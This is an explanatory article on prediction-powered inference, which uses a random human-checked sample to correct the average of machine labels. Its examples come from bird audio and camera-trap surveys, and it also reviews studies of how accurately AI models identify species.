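People do not have to read everything to correct an estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, combines machine labels for a whole dataset with human labels for a random sample of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from an older method in survey sampling called the difference estimator. For an average or a percentage, the estimate is

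machine mean over all items + mean of (human label − machine label) in the sample

The first part uses all the data but contains the machine's errors. The second part estimates the average error and removes it.

Suppose a classifier reports a bird in 8% of 100,000 clips, and an expert listens to 500 clips chosen at random.

| | Machine reports the bird | Machine does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
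| Expert hears the bird | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Expert does not | 20 | 455 | 475 |
| Total | 41 | 459 | 500 |

The expert found the bird in 16 fewer clips than the machine did, which is 3.2% of the sample. The corrected estimate is therefore 8% − 3.2%, or 4.8%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²ᵈ/n + σ²ᶠ/N)

Here σ²ᵈ is the variance of the differences between human and machine labels, σ²ᶠ is the variance of the machine labels, n is 500 and N is 100,000. The difference is −1 for 20 clips, +1 for four and zero for the rest, so σ²ᵈ is 0.047. The margin is 1.9 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the small human sample.

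The expert's 500 labels alone would have given 5%, also with a margin of 1.9 points. The correction removed a large error from the machine's 8%, but the 100,000 machine labels added no precision. With 24 disagreements in the sample, the differences between the machine's and the expert's labels vary almost as much as the expert's labels do.

A better classifier narrows the margin. Suppose it reports the bird in 5.6% of all clips and in 28 of the 500 the expert checked. The expert agrees with 24 of those 28 and finds one that the classifier missed, so there are only five disagreements. The estimate is 5.0%, and the margin falls to 0.9 points, about half that of the human sample alone. Without the classifier, the expert would have to listen to more than 2,000 clips to get the same margin.

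A later version, called PPI++, multiplies the machine labels by a number λ (lambda) that depends on how useful they are. Setting λ to 0 leaves the machine labels out, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for the best value. In the example with 24 disagreements, λ is about 0.5, and the estimate becomes 4.9% with a margin of 1.5 points. The paper also gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between human and machine labels. Here R² is 0.40, so about 300 human labels combined with the machine labels would give the same precision as 500 human labels alone.

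Developers can use the same method to evaluate AI systems, with an automatic score for every answer and human ratings for a few. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the human ratings alone. With λ fixed at 1, poor automatic scores can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone would.

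### What the correction requires

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for PPI. The reviewed items must come from the same population as the rest. If experts label only the clear recordings, the correction will be wrong for the noisy ones, and an estimate from the human labels alone will be wrong too. The model must also not have been trained on the reviewed items, because its errors on them would then be unusually small and the margin of error too narrow. Using a Merlin recording that was already in the app's training data as a reviewed item would break this rule.

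The sample that experts check also has to match the quantity being estimated. Checking random clips can correct an estimate of the share of clips that contain a bird species, but not of the share of sites it occupies. To correct an occupancy estimate, experts would have to establish whether the species is present at each site in a random sample, which takes far more work than checking one clip per site.

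Rare classes are a problem here too. If a bird calls in 0.02% of clips, a random sample of 500 has a 90% chance of containing no calls. The expert and the machine may both label all 500 clips empty, and the formula will give a margin close to zero. But with no disagreements in 500 clips, the machine's error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, 30 times the share of clips that contain the bird. It would be better to check more of the clips in which the machine reports the bird. The estimate stays valid if the team samples at random within each group, clips with a reported bird and clips without, and weights the results by group size.

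A correction can also show that the data are too weak to support a conclusion. Baumann and colleagues tested two methods related to PPI. Both reduced false findings to the expected rate, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-finding rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction. However, 100 labels are too few to detect many real effects. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

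### Random samples and targeted review

Experts can check a random sample to estimate how wrong the labels are on average, or target their review to correct the labels that matter most, but neither method can replace the other. If the expert in the first example had checked only the 41 clips in which the machine reported the bird, the average difference would have been −49 percentage points. Adding this to 8% would give an estimate of −41%, which is impossible.

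Prediction-powered inference (PPI) normally needs people to review a representative sample of recordings. Haucke and colleagues designed ACORN to choose an unrepresentative sample for review, and it also uses the scores of the unreviewed recordings. Targeted review often takes less work than representative sampling when the goal is to estimate occupancy.

*Which camera-trap images to review?* (Tabak, 2026) compared ways of choosing images for review in four fully labelled surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. The table shows how far, on average, each method's occupancy estimates were from those of a full review.

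| Method | Average error in occupancy |
|---|---|
| SpeciesNet labels without review, where it knew the local animals | 6–12 percentage points |
| SpeciesNet labels without review, in Malawi | 24 points |
| Random review of 25% of images | 16–24 points |
| Two-step targeted review of 15–27% of images | 4 points or less |

Random review did worse than no review in surveys of animals that SpeciesNet could recognize, because Tabak counted only reviewed images as detections, which discarded three-quarters of the data. PPI, which this comparison did not test, would have kept the machine labels and used the reviewed sample to correct them.

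In the two-step method, people first review two capture events (bursts of pictures) from each camera. They then check the most confident suggestion for each unconfirmed combination of species, site and week, and retrain a classifier after every round. They stop when five reviews produce fewer than one new confirmation. SpeciesNet alone had missed the Canada lynx, but this method estimated its occupancy well, probably because the retrained classifier had learned to recognise it. Reviewing the least certain pictures first, as active learning often does, was little better than choosing at random.

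### General-purpose AI as a species identifier

Gustavo Paez Salamanca's study *Is conservation AI ready?*, published in the *Biodiversity Data Journal* in November 2026, tested OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates from Colombia. The model named the correct species in 9.5% of them, according to Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*. It was right for about 17–19% of mammals and reptiles but fewer than 5% of amphibians, birds and fishes. It generally did better on species with more public photographs.

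The test was hard. Besides the picture, the model had only the information that the animal was in Colombia, and it had to name a species even when the picture did not show enough to identify one. The pictures were also ordinary photographs, not camera-trap images.

The study separately describes a few camera-trap cases. In one, an AI system misidentified a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*, as a raccoon relative that does not live in Colombia, even though the system had the location. In another, it gave a porcupine an outdated name because scientists had recognised the animal as a separate species only in 2025. A range filter could catch the first mistake, and an up-to-date species list could catch the second.

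*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses when it tested AI models on identifiable photographs of 3,442 bird species. GPT-5 named the right species 10.4% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%, though both named the right genus, the next group up, about half the time. The test also included photographs that do not show enough to identify the species, for example because only the bird's song would distinguish it. The models were barely better than chance at telling these from the identifiable ones. Rewording the instructions sometimes changed the share of photographs a model declined to identify from 3% to 23%.

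A shorter list of possible species makes the task much easier. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, gave a list of 96 species to four general-purpose models small enough to run on a computer in the field. They compared these models with BioCLIP, a much smaller model trained on pictures of living things.

| | Clear photographs | Camera-trap images |
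|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 31–57% correct | 18–34% correct |
| BioCLIP | 89% correct | 71% correct |

Specialist training clearly helped, but BioCLIP lost about as much accuracy on camera-trap images as the best general-purpose model did. Without the list, the general-purpose models named nonexistent species in 6–10% of their answers. A name lookup can catch these invented species, but it can't detect when a real species name is given to the wrong animal.

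GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their companies' strongest models, so newer ones may do considerably better. These results are a reason to test a chatbot before using it for wildlife records, but they aren't evidence of a lasting limit on what chatbots can do.

### Whether better models make review unnecessary

There is a good case for less review. Cowans (2026) writes in *wildtag.ai* that automatic classification has "largely solved" the problem of processing camera-trap images by hand. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reports that language models match or outperform the online workers researchers used to pay on many objective text tasks, such as finding names in a document. People also get tired and make mistakes. If a model's errors are too few to change a decision, checking its labels wastes an expert's time.

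Some researchers hope to replace human checks with a second machine. *Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing detections from cameras and sound recorders, which is useful where no labelled test data exist. If both detect the same species, the identification is more likely to be right. But a camera often misses animals that a microphone can hear, so a disagreement does not show which was wrong.

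Cowans still includes expert validation in the wildtag.ai software, and one reason to keep it is that detections of rare species are more likely to be wrong. In an earlier example, one false alarm per 1,000 clips meant a precision of only 14% for a rare species, compared with 94% for a common one. With ten times fewer false alarms, precision for the rare species would rise to about 62%. Reaching 94% would require 100 times fewer.

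Larger surveys can also cancel out the benefit of a more accurate detector. If the daily false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% but recording lasts 300 days instead of 30, a site without the species still has a 26% chance of at least one false detection. Better software makes longer surveys practical, so lower error rates and longer surveys are likely to come together.

Conditions also change after a test. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a newer version of BioCLIP, on images from 546 cameras. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but 50–80% at another 162. The researchers gave the model a list of the species at each camera and left species with very few images out of the main results, so accuracy could be lower in ordinary use.

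Training the model on earlier pictures from the same camera did not reliably improve its accuracy. At 20 of the cameras, simple retraining reduced average accuracy on later pictures from 76% to 53%, because the animals and backgrounds changed and there were few pictures of some species. A more careful method raised it to 82%.

A team also cannot know that a model's error rate has fallen without checking some of its labels, and lower error rates take more checks to confirm. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks. Better models do reduce the work of correcting labels, and they make PPI estimates more precise for the same number of checks. For common, distinctive classes, a team may eventually need to check only a small random sample from time to time.

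### Where the comparison fails

Ecologists can often go back to the original recording, which is one of several advantages that other fields may lack. If someone doubts a detection ten years later, an expert can listen to the clip or run it through a better classifier. A company that deletes private messages after a model has labelled them cannot check the labels this way, and neither can anyone else who keeps only the labels.

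The species in a clear photograph is a matter of fact, even if experts sometimes get it wrong, but whether a news report blames an official can depend on the reader. When it does, PPI corrects the machine's average to match the judgments of the people who labelled the sample, and a different group might give a different answer. This matters for the Russian television study, where the original labels came from online workers rather than a known truth.

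Ecologists can also survey a site repeatedly while whether a species is present there stays the same, and occupancy models use these repeat surveys to estimate how often animals are missed. Labels for a single essay or medical note can't be checked this way by having the same model read it ten times, because the model would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

An organisation that cannot keep all its original data can still have people label a random sample before deletion. In the example above, an expert would need to listen to only 500 of the 100,000 clips. Once the recordings are gone, better software or statistics cannot replace that check.
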